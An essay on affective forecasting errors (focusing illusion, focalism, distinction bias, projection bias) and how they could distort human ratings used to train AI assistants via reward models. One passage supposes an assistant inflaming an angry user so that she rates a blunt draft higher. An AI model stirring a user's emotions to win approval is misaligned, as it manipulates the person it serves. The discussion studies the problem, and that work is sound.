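Schkade and Kahneman's main study involved 1,993 students at two universities in the American Midwest and two in southern California. Some students rated their satisfaction with their lives, and with eleven aspects of them, on a scale from −5 to +5. Others rated how satisfied a student who shared their values and interests would be at one of the other universities. The table shows how much higher the ratings were for California than for the Midwest, adjusted for differences such as sex and ethnicity.

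| | Students' ratings of their own lives | Midwesterners' predictions | Californians' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life overall | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Climate | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.45 |
| Cultural opportunities | 0.10 | 1.27 | 2.12 |

Students in the two regions were equally satisfied with their lives, but both groups expected Californians to be happier. They were roughly right about the weather, as Californians did like their climate much more, with a difference of four points for winter weather. But they overestimated how much this would matter to life as a whole. If the whole predicted difference came from climate, the students assumed that each extra point of satisfaction with the climate adds about a fifth to a quarter of a point to satisfaction with life, whereas it added nothing in their ratings of their own lives.

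Two further results suggest that attention was responsible. Students rated climate as more important for someone in the other region than for someone in their own (3.28 against 3.06 on a five-point scale). Once Schkade and Kahneman controlled for the students' predictions about climate, the predicted difference in overall satisfaction was no longer significant.

Neither result is decisive. The difference in importance is small. Students who believed that life in California is better might have rated everything there more highly, including the weather, which would produce much the same statistical pattern. Californians also expected job prospects to be nearly a point better in California, though students' ratings of their own prospects showed no such advantage. Schkade and Kahneman acknowledge that such a general belief may have influenced some ratings.

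They had also told half of the students that the survey was about the effect of climate on well-being. This did not change how important students thought climate was, so mentioning a subject does not always give it more weight. Imagining life somewhere else, where the weather is the obvious difference, apparently did give climate more weight.

Nobody in the study moved, so it doesn't show whether moving to Los Angeles would have made a student from Ohio happier or left her missing her family. It does show that a common belief about which place makes people happier didn't match how satisfied people in each place said they were.

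### Income and the rest of the day

Money is the obvious thing to focus on in a job offer. In *Would You Be Happier If You Were Richer?*, Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2006) asked working women what percentage of the previous day they had spent in a bad mood, and to estimate the figure for people in various circumstances, such as those on low and high incomes. The researchers then compared these estimates with what women in those circumstances had reported about themselves.

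| Groups compared | Reported difference in time spent in a bad mood | Predicted difference |
|---|---|---|
| Household income under $20,000, or over $100,000 | 12.2 points | 32.0 points |
| No health insurance, or excellent benefits | 4.5 points | 30.5 points |
| Close supervision at work, or definitely not | 17.4 points | 42.1 points |
| Women over 40: living alone, or married | −1.7 points | 13.2 points |

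The women greatly overestimated every difference, and nearly all of the error was about the worse-off group. They guessed that people with low incomes spend 58% of their time in a bad mood, but the real figure was 32%. For people with high incomes, they guessed 26%, and the real figure was 20%. On these figures, someone comparing a good salary with a poor one would be most wrong about life on the poor one.

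The income comparison includes only 64 women with low incomes and 59 with high ones. It also compares different people, so it can't show how a pay rise affects one person.

Kahneman and colleagues suspect that the usual survey questions about happiness create a focusing illusion. In an earlier experiment, students said how happy they were with life and how many dates they had been on in the past month. When the happiness question came first, the answers were almost unrelated (later papers give the correlation as either −0.012 or 0.12). When the dating question came first, the correlation was 0.66. Apparently people don't have a ready answer to how happy they are, so they work one out from whatever is on their minds when someone asks.

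In the same way, a question about life satisfaction may make people think of their income and status. Among 745 women in Columbus, Ohio, household income had a correlation of 0.32 with life satisfaction, but 0.06 with how happy they had felt the previous day, averaged over everything they did. In a study of 374 workers questioned roughly every 25 minutes during a working day, people with higher personal incomes were no happier.

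How people spend their time is also part of the explanation. American men with family incomes above $100,000 spent 37% of their waking time working and commuting and 20% on passive leisure such as watching television. For men with family incomes below $20,000, the figures were 29% and 35%. In the Columbus data, working and commuting had the lowest average happiness of any group of activities and the highest stress. Yet someone who imagines being richer is likely to picture a large television or a golf course. The woman has made a factual error if she expects the new job to give her more free evenings, but she is under the focusing illusion if she knows she will be on the train until eight and still thinks mainly about the salary.

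Later research has found a stronger link between money and feelings. In 2021 the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth reported, from a large study that surveyed people through their phones, that moment-to-moment happiness keeps rising with income well above $75,000 a year. Two years later he, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers concluded that this is true of most people, and that the benefit levels off only among the least happy fifth. The near-zero correlations in the 2006 paper therefore probably understate the link. These findings do not show that people predict the effects of money accurately, and the women in the Texas sample could still have overestimated a real effect.

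Dunn, Gilbert and Wilson, in *If Money Doesn't Make You Happy*, call the relationship between money and happiness "surprisingly weak" and suggest that this may be partly because of how people spend their money. They recommend, for example, spending more on experiences than on things. On that view, the woman's hopes for the salary could be reasonable if she spent it on train tickets to see her friends.

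### Football fans and an ordinary Monday

Focalism is this error applied to an event. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) illustrate it with a football fan who imagines his team winning and forgets that his car will still need repairs.

If people make this mistake because they forget the rest of their lives, reminding them should help. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues tested this in *Focalism* (2000) with 88 students in Virginia who cared about their universities' football teams. A month or two before a match, the students predicted how happy they would be in general on the day of the match and on the days after it, if their team won and if it lost. About half of them first filled in a seemingly unrelated diary questionnaire about one day just after the match. They estimated how many hours they would spend on ten activities, such as classes, meals and friends, and then wrote down what they would probably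 be doing in each hour.

Students who had filled in the diary expected the result to affect them less over the following three days and expected to think about it less. Their predictions for the day of the match were about the same as everyone else's. In another season, Wilson and colleagues asked students early in the week to list what they had been thinking about that day. Three of the 283 answers given after a weekend match mentioned the football.

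To test whether the diary made predictions more accurate, the next study followed 27 fans through a match their team won. The table shows how much happier than usual they expected to be, and how happy they were the day after, on a nine-point scale.

| | Predicted change | Reported change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diary | +1.43 | −0.14 | 1.57 |
| Diary | +0.08 | −0.54 | 0.62 |

The error was about 60% smaller in the diary group, but with so few people this is weak evidence that the diary reduced it. The standard test of the difference gave p = 0.10. A test designed around the pattern Wilson and colleagues expected was clearly significant, but such a test is easier to pass.

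Two more studies used imaginary events and measured only predictions. In one, 73 students imagined an accident that killed the crews of a space shuttle and a space station. A diary of neutral activities such as cooking moderated their predictions about as much as a diary that included pleasant and unpleasant ones. The diary therefore seems to work by reminding people that they will be thinking about something else, rather than by reminding them of pleasures that will cheer them up. In the other study, students predicted their happiness after an imaginary American victory over Iraq. Filling in a diary for a typical weekday halved the rise they expected, from 2.16 points to 1.08.

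Levine and colleagues' later objection about wording applies here too, since a diary full of classes and meals might just have made the question about general happiness clearer. Wilson and colleagues considered this possibility and replied that in an earlier study of the 1996 presidential election, people still felt less than they had predicted even when researchers reminded them of the election before asking how they felt. The diary also made students expect to think less about the match, while Levine and colleagues' extra questions did not make students expect to think less about their grades. The diary therefore probably does more than clarify the question.

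A reminder of ordinary life makes predictions more moderate, which improves them only if they were too extreme. None of these studies tested the diary on an event that really would fill a person's thoughts for months, such as caring for a dying parent. For an event like that, a diary of classes and meals might make the forecast worse.

### Houses, homes and what varies

Moving house is closer to the woman's decision than football is. Harvard assigns students by lottery to the residential Houses where they live for three years after their first year. Elizabeth Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert studied students' predictions about these Houses in 2003. According to the Happier Lives Institute's summary, students expected the buildings' physical features, which vary a lot, to affect their happiness more than social life, which varies less. When the researchers asked directly, the same students said that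 social life mattered more.

The Harvard Crimson (2010) reported that this mistake led students to overestimate how happy they would be in the attractive Houses and how miserable they would be in the others. The comparison is unusually good because the lottery assigned students to Houses at random, so those in the attractive Houses should have been much the same as those elsewhere. The students in California had chosen where to study.

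The Happier Lives Institute calls this pattern an isolation effect. When people compare options, they ignore what the options have in common and focus on what differs. This can be sensible. Suppose two Houses offer the same social life, but a student would be 4 points more satisfied with the building in one of them. If the building counts for a tenth of her happiness while she lives there, that House is better by 0.4 points. If she thinks only about the buildings, she exaggerates the difference tenfold, to 4 points, but still prefers the right House. The exaggeration matters only if she gives something up for the better building, for example by paying more rent or living further from her friends.

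People do make such exchanges when they buy a home. *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2020) used repeated surveys of the same people to compare the life satisfaction home buyers expected in five years with what they later reported. Moving into their own home was associated with higher satisfaction, but buyers overestimated the long-term gain. These were real decisions about large sums of money, and the forecasts were about life in general. The result doesn't show that attention caused the error, because buyers who thought about more than the new kitchen could still have underestimated how quickly they would get used to the home.

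### Two answers side by side

In 2004, the psychologists Christopher Hsee and Jiao Zhang described a related error called distinction bias. Differences between options seem larger when people compare them side by side than when they live with one of them. A slight difference in sharpness between two televisions is obvious when they are next to each other in a shop, but at home the owner has only one screen and watches the film. The Crimson quoted a similar warning from research on money and happiness: "Comparison shopping may sometimes come at a cost".

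In the weighted sum, the focusing illusion changes the weights $w_k$, while distinction bias inflates the differences $d_k$. Distinction bias could make a buyer overpay for sharpness even if she knows exactly how little it matters to her, because the difference looks bigger in the shop than it will at home.

A person who compares two answers from an assistant is like a shopper comparing two products side by side. She may notice that one answer is slightly warmer or has neater headings because the other is beside it. She then follows the advice in one of them, and for the next two years has nothing to compare it with. Applying distinction bias to assistants is an inference from research on other kinds of choice.

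The inference matters because reward models learn from how many raters prefer an answer, not how much each rater cares. Suppose that ninety out of a hundred raters prefer a neatly laid-out answer to a slightly untidy one. The best-fitting scores put the neater answer 2.2 points ahead. Suppose that in another pair, one answer mentions a serious drawback of the move, and only sixty out of a hundred raters notice this and prefer that answer. It leads by 0.41 points. The obvious difference, which hardly matters afterwards, therefore earns a bigger reward than the important one, which is easy to miss. Distinction bias adds to this by making raters who would have been indifferent reliably prefer the neater answer.

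Comparison also makes many qualities of an answer easier to judge. If two answers give different figures for the tax on the woman's new salary, she can see that at least one is wrong and look it up. If she read only one, she would probably believe it. A thumbs-up on a single answer is closer to how the user will experience it and should suffer less from distinction bias, but a single answer also determines more of what she has in view.

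### What raters of AI answers reward

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (October 2026), Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied what people reward when they compare answers. They analysed PRISM, a public set of ratings that researchers collected from paid online participants in late 2023. The 1,396 participants first said how important it was to them that an AI system's responses be factual, safe, creative and so on. They then held several conversations. In each one, up to four of 21 language models answered the participant's first message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100, for a total of 29,347 ratings. The highest and lowest ratings in a conversation were typically 52 points apart.

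To find out what raters rewarded, Chen and colleagues measured twelve features of each answer's text. Seven were text proxies, or measurable stand-ins for the attributes in the survey. For "factual and informative", for example, they counted the numbers and capitalised words per hundred words. The survey had not asked about the other five, which included length, the use of lists and headings, and language in which the model refuses or stresses that it is only an AI.

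Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same message, controlling for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared. Length had the strongest association with ratings. Answers one standard deviation longer, a typical amount of variation, were rated 5.6 points higher. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.9 points higher, and refusal language with ratings 2.1 points lower. Among the proxies, relevance to the user's message was associated with an increase of 3.7 points and coherence with 1.6, while cautionary language had almost no association. Together, the five features outside the survey explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven proxies did. Even all twelve left most of the variation unexplained.

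This resembles the Harvard housing study, where people said one thing mattered and then chose by something more visible, but there are good reasons to read it differently. Most of the proxies were poor. The number of figures and capitalised words in an answer was almost unrelated to how factual participants thought it was, but longer answers did seem more factual to them. Participants may have valued facts, as they said, and used length as a sign of them. They may even have been right to, because the typical answer was only 57 words long and an answer that short leaves out a great deal.

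Chen and colleagues also tried a better measure, estimating each model's strength on an attribute from other participants' opinions. With this measure, people who gave an attribute higher priority did tend to give higher ratings to models that others thought strong on it. Their priorities had influenced their ratings, but the proxies had not shown this.

Some of the preference for longer answers was also deliberate. From participants' written comments, Chen and colleagues identified 24% who had asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% who had asked for shorter ones. Both figures are probably too low, because the rules for spotting such requests missed most of them. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. A user who asks for more detail and then rates detailed answers highly is not obviously making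 a mistake.

Participants gave all their ratings during the session, so Chen and colleagues did not measure whether anyone valued the longer answers more or less after using them. Their study therefore shows which answers users rated higher, not that users were wrong to do so. It also used models from 2023 with a limit on answer length, and people who prefer eighty words to forty may feel differently about eight hundred.

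## Projection bias: judging the future by the present state

People can know all the relevant facts and still forecast badly, because they react to those facts in their present state. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003) gives the example of people who plan a summer holiday in winter and choose somewhere too warm. They know that August will be hot, but in January they can't feel how unwelcome more heat will be. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin call this error projection bias. People usually understand the direction in which their tastes will change, but they underestimate how much.

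### The model

Let $u(c,s)$ stand for how good an experience $c$ is for a person in state $s$. The experience can be eating a meal, owning a car or living with an illness. The state is whatever affects her tastes at the time, such as hunger, anger, an addiction or the income she is used to. Suppose she is now in state $s'$ and wants to predict how good the experience will be when she is in state $s$. Loewenstein and colleagues write her prediction as $\tilde{u}(c,s \mid s')$ and assume that it is a weighted average:

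$$\tilde{u}(c,s \mid s') = (1-\alpha)\,u(c,s) + \alpha\,u(c,s').$$

$u(c,s)$ is the true answer, and $u(c,s')$ is how good the experience would be if she had it in her present state. The number $\alpha$, which lies between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the bias. At 0 she predicts correctly, at 1 she assumes her tastes will stay exactly as they are, and at one half her prediction is midway between $u(c,s)$ and $u(c,s')$.

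Suppose that the woman's manager at her present job gives her best project to a colleague. At eleven that night she is still furious, and she asks an assistant to write to the manager. It drafts a blunt message that calls him a coward and copies in his boss, and a measured one that says she is disappointed and asks to talk. She correctly predicts how he would reply to each, so the only open question is how she will feel tomorrow about having sent whichever draft she chooses. The table scores that feeling from −10 to +10, with $\alpha$ set to one half.

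| | If she were still angry | Once she is calm | Tonight's prediction for tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt draft | +8 | −4 | +2.0 |
| Measured draft | 0 | +3 | +1.5 |

She rates the blunt draft half a point higher than the other, but by breakfast she would rate it seven points lower. She expects to calm down somewhat, since she predicts only +2 for a message that would feel like +8 tonight, but her rating will change twice as much as she expects.

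With these figures, she picks the blunt draft whenever $\alpha$ is above about 0.47. Below that she picks the measured draft but underestimates its advantage. Loewenstein and colleagues include things said "in a fit of rage" among the likely effects of projection bias, but they have no data on them. Some of the users who regretted sending messages Claude had drafted may have made this mistake.

For simplicity, the model assumes that the woman knows she will be calm tomorrow and misjudges only how calm will change her tastes. Loewenstein and colleagues say the results would be much the same if she instead expected to be angry all week. The model also uses the same $\alpha$ for every state, but people may be good at predicting how they will feel when thirsty and bad at predicting how they will feel when addicted to cocaine. A calm person might also predict her anger better than an angry person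 predicts her calm.

### Snacks for next week

*Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) reports a clear experiment on projection bias. The researchers offered 200 people at workplaces in Amsterdam a free snack, which they would receive a week later. The options were apples and bananas, which other people had rated as healthy, and crisps, nuts and chocolate bars, which they had rated as unhealthy. Half of the participants chose just after lunch and half chose late in the afternoon, when most people would be hungry. Within each half, 50 people expected the snack just after lunch the following week and 50 expected it late in the afternoon.

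| Share choosing an unhealthy snack | For a time when they would be hungry | For a time when they would be full |
|---|---|---|
| Chose while hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose while full | 56% | 26% |

Participants took their future hunger into account. Hungry people chose far less junk food for a time when they would be full than for a time when they would be hungry. But their present hunger also affected the choice, although it had no bearing on what they would want in a week. Both effects were statistically significant.

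These figures allow a rough estimate of $\alpha$. Loewenstein and colleagues treat the choices of people who were in the same state both times as their true tastes, which gives 78% for hungry people and 26% for full ones. Hungry people choosing for a full self should therefore have dropped from 78% to 26%, but they dropped only to 42%. That leaves about 31% of the gap, so $\alpha$ is about 0.31. Full people choosing for a hungry self rose from 26% to only 56%, which leaves 42% of the gap and gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.42. These values are only indications, because shares of people are not utilities. At either value, the woman would narrowly have preferred the measured draft. Nobody knows whether anger distorts forecasts more than hunger does.

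Read and van Leeuwen call what they measured an empathy gap. Economists and psychologists describe strong bodily or emotional states, such as hunger, anger, fear, craving and sexual arousal, as "hot", and their absence as "cold". George Loewenstein had proposed that a person in one kind of state finds it hard to imagine how she will feel in the other, much as she finds it hard to understand someone else's feelings. In a cold-to-hot gap, someone who has just eaten a huge dinner says he will skip breakfast, then eats it as usual the next morning. In a hot-to-cold gap, a hungry person orders more food than he can finish. The woman with the two drafts is also predicting from hot to cold.

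Most earlier experiments had tested only the cold-to-hot gap. In one, participants chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a general knowledge quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate, presumably because they didn't foresee how curious the questions would make them. Read and van Leeuwen found gaps of about the same size in both directions. They suspected that hot-to-cold predictions are rarer in everyday life, because people in a hot state are usually too absorbed in the present to make plans. An assistant that can write a resignation letter in ten seconds makes it easier for people in a hot state to act on a plan before the mood passes.

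They varied the time of day and did not measure hunger, so people in the late afternoon may also have been more tired or bored than people after lunch. Their choices for next week may have been affected by tiredness or boredom rather than hunger, though these are also passing states.

It is also unclear which choice to treat as correct. About half of the participants chose an unhealthy snack in advance. A week later the researchers returned, claimed not to know what anyone had picked, and let everybody choose again. This time about 83% took an unhealthy snack, going by the published numbers of people who switched. Even people who were hungry both times switched towards chocolate, although they knew how hunger felt when they first chose. Read and van Leeuwen attribute the switch to impatience, meaning that people give extra weight to pleasure they can have at once. Advance choices made while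 hungry were closer to what people would want when they ate, but those made while full were closer to what most people would call sensible. The researchers did not ask anybody afterwards whether they were glad of their snack.

### Coats, convertibles and tedious work

For something that lasts, today's feelings should hardly matter. Suppose a coat will last for 200 days of wear and give an average of 1 point of benefit a day, and its price is worth 250 points. It isn't worth buying, because 200 is less than 250. On a bitterly cold day, though, the coat feels worth 2 points a day. In the model of Loewenstein and colleagues, the buyer overestimates the coat's total value by

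$$\alpha D(m_1 - \bar{m}),$$

where $D$ is the number of days it will last, $m_1$ is what it seems worth today and $\bar{m}$ is its average worth. With $\alpha$ at one half, that adds 100 points, so the coat appears to be worth 300 and she buys it. On a mild day she would underestimate it in the same way.

If she had only one chance to buy, she would be as likely to miss a good coat as to buy a bad one. But she can normally come back to the shop and correct a mistaken refusal, whereas she usually can't undo a mistaken purchase. One very cold day is therefore enough for her to end up with a bad coat. Likewise, the woman might decide against sending the blunt draft on nine evenings and send it on the tenth.

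Catalogue orders allow a test of this outside the laboratory because customers can return what they buy. Economists who analysed orders for cold-weather items found that people were influenced too much by the weather on the day they ordered. They estimated that a customer is 3.95 percent more likely to return an item if the temperature that day is 30°F (about 17°C) lower, so about 104 customers return an item where 100 otherwise would have. The effect is small, but a return is closer to a hindsight judgement than anything else in this research, because the same person assesses the same coat twice, the second time when the weather has probably changed.

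*The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (2015) reports that the choice of a convertible or a four-wheel-drive depends heavily on the weather at the time of purchase. Since people typically keep a car for years, one sunny afternoon should be little evidence of how much they will enjoy a convertible. The researchers considered a range of rational explanations, but none could fully account for the effect.

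In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019), 100 participants decided over seven weeks how many dull transcription tasks they would do at various wages, some immediately and some on later dates. They wanted to do 4–12% fewer tasks when asked just after a bout of work than when asked just before one. Tiredness is a good reason to do less work now, but not to sign up for less work next month.

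### Could something else explain these results?

Impatience can't explain the snack result, because hungry and full participants who chose in advance all had to wait a week for their snack. Augenblick and Rabin, who estimated impatience separately, found that participants preferred 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was for any future date. This implies that people gave future effort about 83% of the weight they gave immediate effort. Participants largely failed to foresee this when predicting how much they would choose to do. Impatience is also a poor explanation for coats and cars. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that it explains overeating crisps much better than buying the wrong durable good, because nearly all of a durable good's benefits come later in any case.

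New information is a more serious rival explanation in the field studies. A first snowfall may show a driver how badly her car handles on ice, and a sunny day lets her try a convertible with the roof down. People may also mistake one cold week for the start of a hard winter, which would lead them to order coats and then return them even if they predicted their own tastes correctly. Buchheim and Kolaska, who studied advance ticket sales for an outdoor cinema, list this kind of mistake about the weather as an explanation alongside projection bias. In that case, customers would expect the weather on the night to be like the weather when they order.

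The car researchers name projection bias and salience as the two main psychological explanations that fit their results, without settling on one. Salience is the tendency of some features of a choice to stand out more than others, which is close to the focusing illusion. When the sun is shining, a folding roof is the most noticeable thing about a car. In the weighted sum used for the focusing illusion, salience would increase the weight that a buyer gives to the roof, while projection bias would increase how much she expects to enjoy it, and both would lead to the same purchase.

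The laboratory results are harder to explain by salience. Augenblick and Rabin's participants were thinking about transcription both times they decided, and the main difference was whether they had just done some. Having just finished might have reminded them how dull the work is, but they had seven weeks to learn that. Hunger does make chocolate more noticeable, so salience is harder to rule out in the snack study.

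There is therefore good evidence that a passing state affects choices about the future, and fairly good evidence that it does so by distorting how people expect to feel. The field studies found the effect when people spent their own money, but they leave its cause uncertain. Loewenstein and colleagues claimed that virtually all the evidence they knew of was consistent with projection bias, with one possible exception. People seem to expect to get used to noise but often become more irritated by it, so they get even the direction of the change wrong.

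### When the state changes between the two ratings

Projection bias can separate immediate approval from a hindsight judgement only if the user's state differs between them. Let $\Delta(s)$ be how much better the first of two answers would turn out than the second for a user in state $s$. When she compares the answers in state $s'$, the bias adds

$$\alpha\,[\Delta(s') - \Delta(s)]$$

to the first answer's lead. This is zero if her state is the same both times. It is also zero if the change of state affects her feelings about both answers equally. A programmer may be tired when he rates two scripts and rested a week later, but he wants a script that works in either case.

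Anger and hunger change within hours. If the woman rates the drafts again at breakfast, most of the bias will be gone, even though she has learned nothing new about her manager. But if a developer asks for her second rating the next time she opens the chat, that may be at eleven at night after another row. Her two ratings would then agree, but both would be wrong compared with how she feels on an ordinary day.

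Other states change over months or years, and these matter more for the job offer. If she takes the job, she will get used to the higher salary. In Loewenstein and colleagues' analysis of spending, what a person enjoys depends partly on how her spending compares with what she is used to, and she underestimates how far that standard will rise. She then spends more than she planned and may work more, or retire later, to keep up that spending. An offer that lets the woman come back after a year also looks more reversible tonight than it will be, because she doesn't foresee how hard it will be to live on the old salary. Loewenstein and colleagues make the same point about purchases with a money-back guarantee, where people don't expect to grow attached to what they have bought.

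In a starker example, only 15% of American high school students who smoked occasionally thought they might be smoking in five years, but 42% were. Projection bias may partly explain this, because the students made their predictions before they had a strong craving. Loewenstein and colleagues suspect that the students were also overoptimistic about their self-control, because heavy smokers, who presumably knew what craving was like, also underestimated how likely they were to keep smoking, though by less (68% expected to, and 80% did).

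Illness changes people's preferences too. In one study, 10% of healthy people said they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy for three more months of life, compared with 42% of people who had cancer. A healthy user who asks an assistant to help her write instructions for her future medical care may approve a draft she would reject when ill. The study compared different people, though, and the patients may simply have known more about chemotherapy.

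For long-lasting conditions, underestimating how far people adapt produces the same error as impact bias, but the remedy seems to differ from the one that worked for football fans. Healthy people who imagined being on dialysis rated their quality of life at 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, while dialysis patients gave 0.56. Loewenstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which getting people to think more carefully about adaptation could bring their estimates closer to those of patients. In the same research, exercises meant to turn people's attention to other parts of life lowered their estimates, making them less accurate. An assistant helping the woman predict her life in the new city might therefore do better to ask how she got used to her last move than what she will be doing on an ordinary Monday.

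### Which users ask, and in what mood

For some requests, nearly all users are in the same mood, so these errors point the same way. People who ask for help with an angry message are mostly angry, and people who ask at two in the morning whether a headache could be a tumour are mostly frightened. If users' moods were unrelated to their requests, the errors would do little more harm than accidental clicks.

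A paid rater who reads the woman's two drafts in the middle of a working day is probably calm and may well prefer the measured one. Here it helps that the rater is in a different state from the user. But raters also project their own states on to other people. In *Failures in Forecasting*, a laboratory study, one group of workers said how willing they were to continue with a tedious task, some while fairly fresh and others after more work. A separate group, who also did the task, guessed the workers' answers. They projected their own present tastes on to the workers, even though the workers' situation was obviously different. The researchers also found evidence, which they call only suggestive, that tiredness distorts people's predictions about others more than predictions about their own future.

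An experiment with coffee mugs found a similar error. People who had just received a mug would sell it for $6.37 on average, while people without one would pay $1.85. The researchers then asked each group to guess the other's price and rewarded accurate guesses. Sellers thought that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers thought that sellers would charge $4.39. Each group adjusted only a little over half of the way from its own price to the other's actual price, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.45. A rater on her eightieth comparison of the day may similarly underestimate how much detail a fresh, curious user would want, though these studies did not test ratings of assistants.

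### Answers that change the user's mood

The model treats the person's state as given, but in a conversation the assistant's replies can change that state before the user rates anything. Suppose the woman is only half as angry when she opens the chat, so that her feelings about the two drafts lie midway between the angry and calm columns of the table. With $\alpha$ at one half, she would predict −1 for the blunt draft and +2.25 for the measured one, and would choose the measured draft. If the assistant's first replies agree that her manager has betrayed her and ask what else he has done, she may be furious by the time the drafts appear, and would then prefer the blunt one by half a point. Training on her rating would reward the assistant for satisfying a preference that its own replies had helped to create.

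An assistant may also calm her down by asking what she wants to happen next or suggesting that she read the draft again in the morning. Her rating will then be closer to the one she would give tomorrow. But she may instead resent being slowed down and press the thumbs-down button while she is still annoyed.

When a user compares two drafts, she normally reads both before choosing, so she judges them in the same mood. But when she gives a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, she is in whatever mood that answer left her in. An answer that stirs her emotions could therefore benefit more from thumbs ratings than from side-by-side comparisons.

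The case for expecting this effect comes mainly from arguments about selling. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that if buyers overestimate how long their present feelings will last, sellers have a reason to excite them with hype, attractive displays and music, and to make it easy to buy quickly. Sellers do this on purpose, but training an assistant on immediate approval could favour exciting replies without any developer intending it.

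Many American states, and the federal government, have cooling-off laws, which let customers cancel certain purchases within a few days. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, these laws let buyers reconsider once their excitement has passed and remove some of sellers' incentive to excite them, because cancelled sales cost money. The equivalent for an assistant would be to ask for the rating the next morning. For an angry message, one night's delay would remove most of the bias, and replies that had worked by making the user angrier would get lower ratings. The same delay would do little for the job offer, because the woman would not yet have started to get used to the salary.

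## When a forecasting error changes which answer wins

If the woman with the job offer expects every feeling to be twice as strong as it will be, her forecasts are badly wrong. She still prefers the right answer, because doubling the value of both "go" and "stay" doesn't change which is higher. A forecasting error changes which answer wins only if it favours the worse answer by more than the real difference between them.

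### Shared errors and errors about one answer

Let $v_i$ be the later value of answer $i$, meaning how good it turns out to be to follow it. Let $f_i$ be the value a person forecasts when she rates the answer. Her forecast can then be written as

$$f_i = a + b\,v_i + e_i.$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ are the same for every answer she is comparing. A cheerful person may expect everything to go a little better than it will, which makes $a$ positive. Someone who overestimates all her feelings has a $b$ above 1. Whatever error remains is $e_i$, which belongs to answer $i$ alone. Subtracting one forecast from the other gives

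$$f_1 - f_2 = b\,(v_1 - v_2) + (e_1 - e_2).$$

The shift $a$ cancels out. If the two answers have the same $e$ and $b$ is positive, the better answer stays ahead however large $b$ is. If answer 1 is the better one, a reversal requires

$$e_2 - e_1 > b\,(v_1 - v_2).$$

Suppose following "stay" would be worth 3 points to the woman and following "go" would be worth 2. She forecasts with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, and her attention to the salary adds an error only to her forecast for "go".

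| | Later value | Forecast with no error specific to "go" | With an extra 1.5 for "go" | With an extra 3 for "go" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stay" | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| "Go" | 2 | 5 | 6.5 | 8 |

To change the order, the extra error has to exceed 2 points, which is $b$ times the one-point gap in later value. With $b$ at 10, it would have to exceed 10 points, so a large shared exaggeration makes the order harder to change if the other errors stay the same size. But if she gives the salary too much weight and also doubles every feeling she imagines, she doubles the salary error too, and the exaggeration no longer makes the order harder to change.

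When two answers are nearly equal in later value, a small forecasting error can reverse their ranking, but the woman loses little by following the worse one. For her to lose five points this way, the error must be more than five times $b$.

Raters can share a forecasting error that affects only one answer. If most of them are too impressed by the salary, they misjudge "go" but not "stay".

### Which biases favour one answer

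Of the three biases, impact bias comes closest to exaggerating all the options alike. The assistant professors in Gilbert and colleagues' study exaggerated the effect of tenure on their happiness about fivefold, but they were right that getting tenure was the better outcome.

Impact bias affects one answer more than the other when people overestimate the emotional effect of some outcomes more than others, as they seem to do with bad events and with rejections they can easily explain away. Gilbert and Ebert's findings seem to show a reversal, since most participants preferred being able to change their choice, even though this made people less happy.

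The focusing illusion usually favours one answer, because people often give too much attention to something on which the options differ. In the earlier example, with $b$ at 1, the woman's attention to the salary caused an error of three points in favour of "go", and any error over one point was enough to reverse the order. But if the options differ only in the thing that gets too much attention, as with the two Harvard Houses, the better option still wins.

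Projection bias depends on the request. A mood that makes the woman gloomier about everything by the same amount only changes $a$. But her anger at her manager added 6 points to her forecast for the blunt draft and took 1.5 from her forecast for the measured one. The difference between these errors is 7.5 points, just enough to reverse the real gap of 7.

The Amsterdam snack study is evidence that such errors can change real choices. Hunger apparently changed the choice of about one in six people who were picking a snack for a time when they would be full.

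### Risky moves and safe ones

Even if the woman forecasts each outcome without favouring either answer, she can still rank the answers wrongly when one involves a gamble. Suppose moving has an even chance of being worth +4 or −2, and staying is worth 0. Moving is worth +1 on average, so it is the better choice.

| How she forecasts the move | If it goes well | If it goes badly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
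| Correctly | +4 | −2 | +1 |
| Both outcomes doubled | +8 | −4 | +2 |
| Only the bad outcome exaggerated, by half | +4 | −3 | +0.5 |
| Only the bad outcome exaggerated, two and a half times | +4 | −5 | −0.5 |

Doubling both outcomes makes the move look even better. In the last row she prefers to stay, and the error about "go" is −1.5 points. In general, if she multiplies good outcomes by $g$ and bad ones by $l$, the forecast average is

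$$\tfrac{1}{2}(4g) - \tfrac{1}{2}(2l) = 2g - l,$$

so staying wins once $l$ is more than twice $g$. The limit depends on how good the gamble is. If the bad outcome were −3.5, the move would be worth only +0.25 on average, and exaggerating the bad outcome about 15% more than the good one would be enough to reverse the order.

People may well exaggerate bad outcomes this much. In the staged job rejection, the women turned down by a panel predicted a drop in happiness three times as large as the one they reported right after the letter, and 1.6 times as large as the one they reported ten minutes later. If the woman forecast her hopes correctly, exaggerating her fears threefold would make her stay, but exaggerating them by a factor of 1.6 would not.

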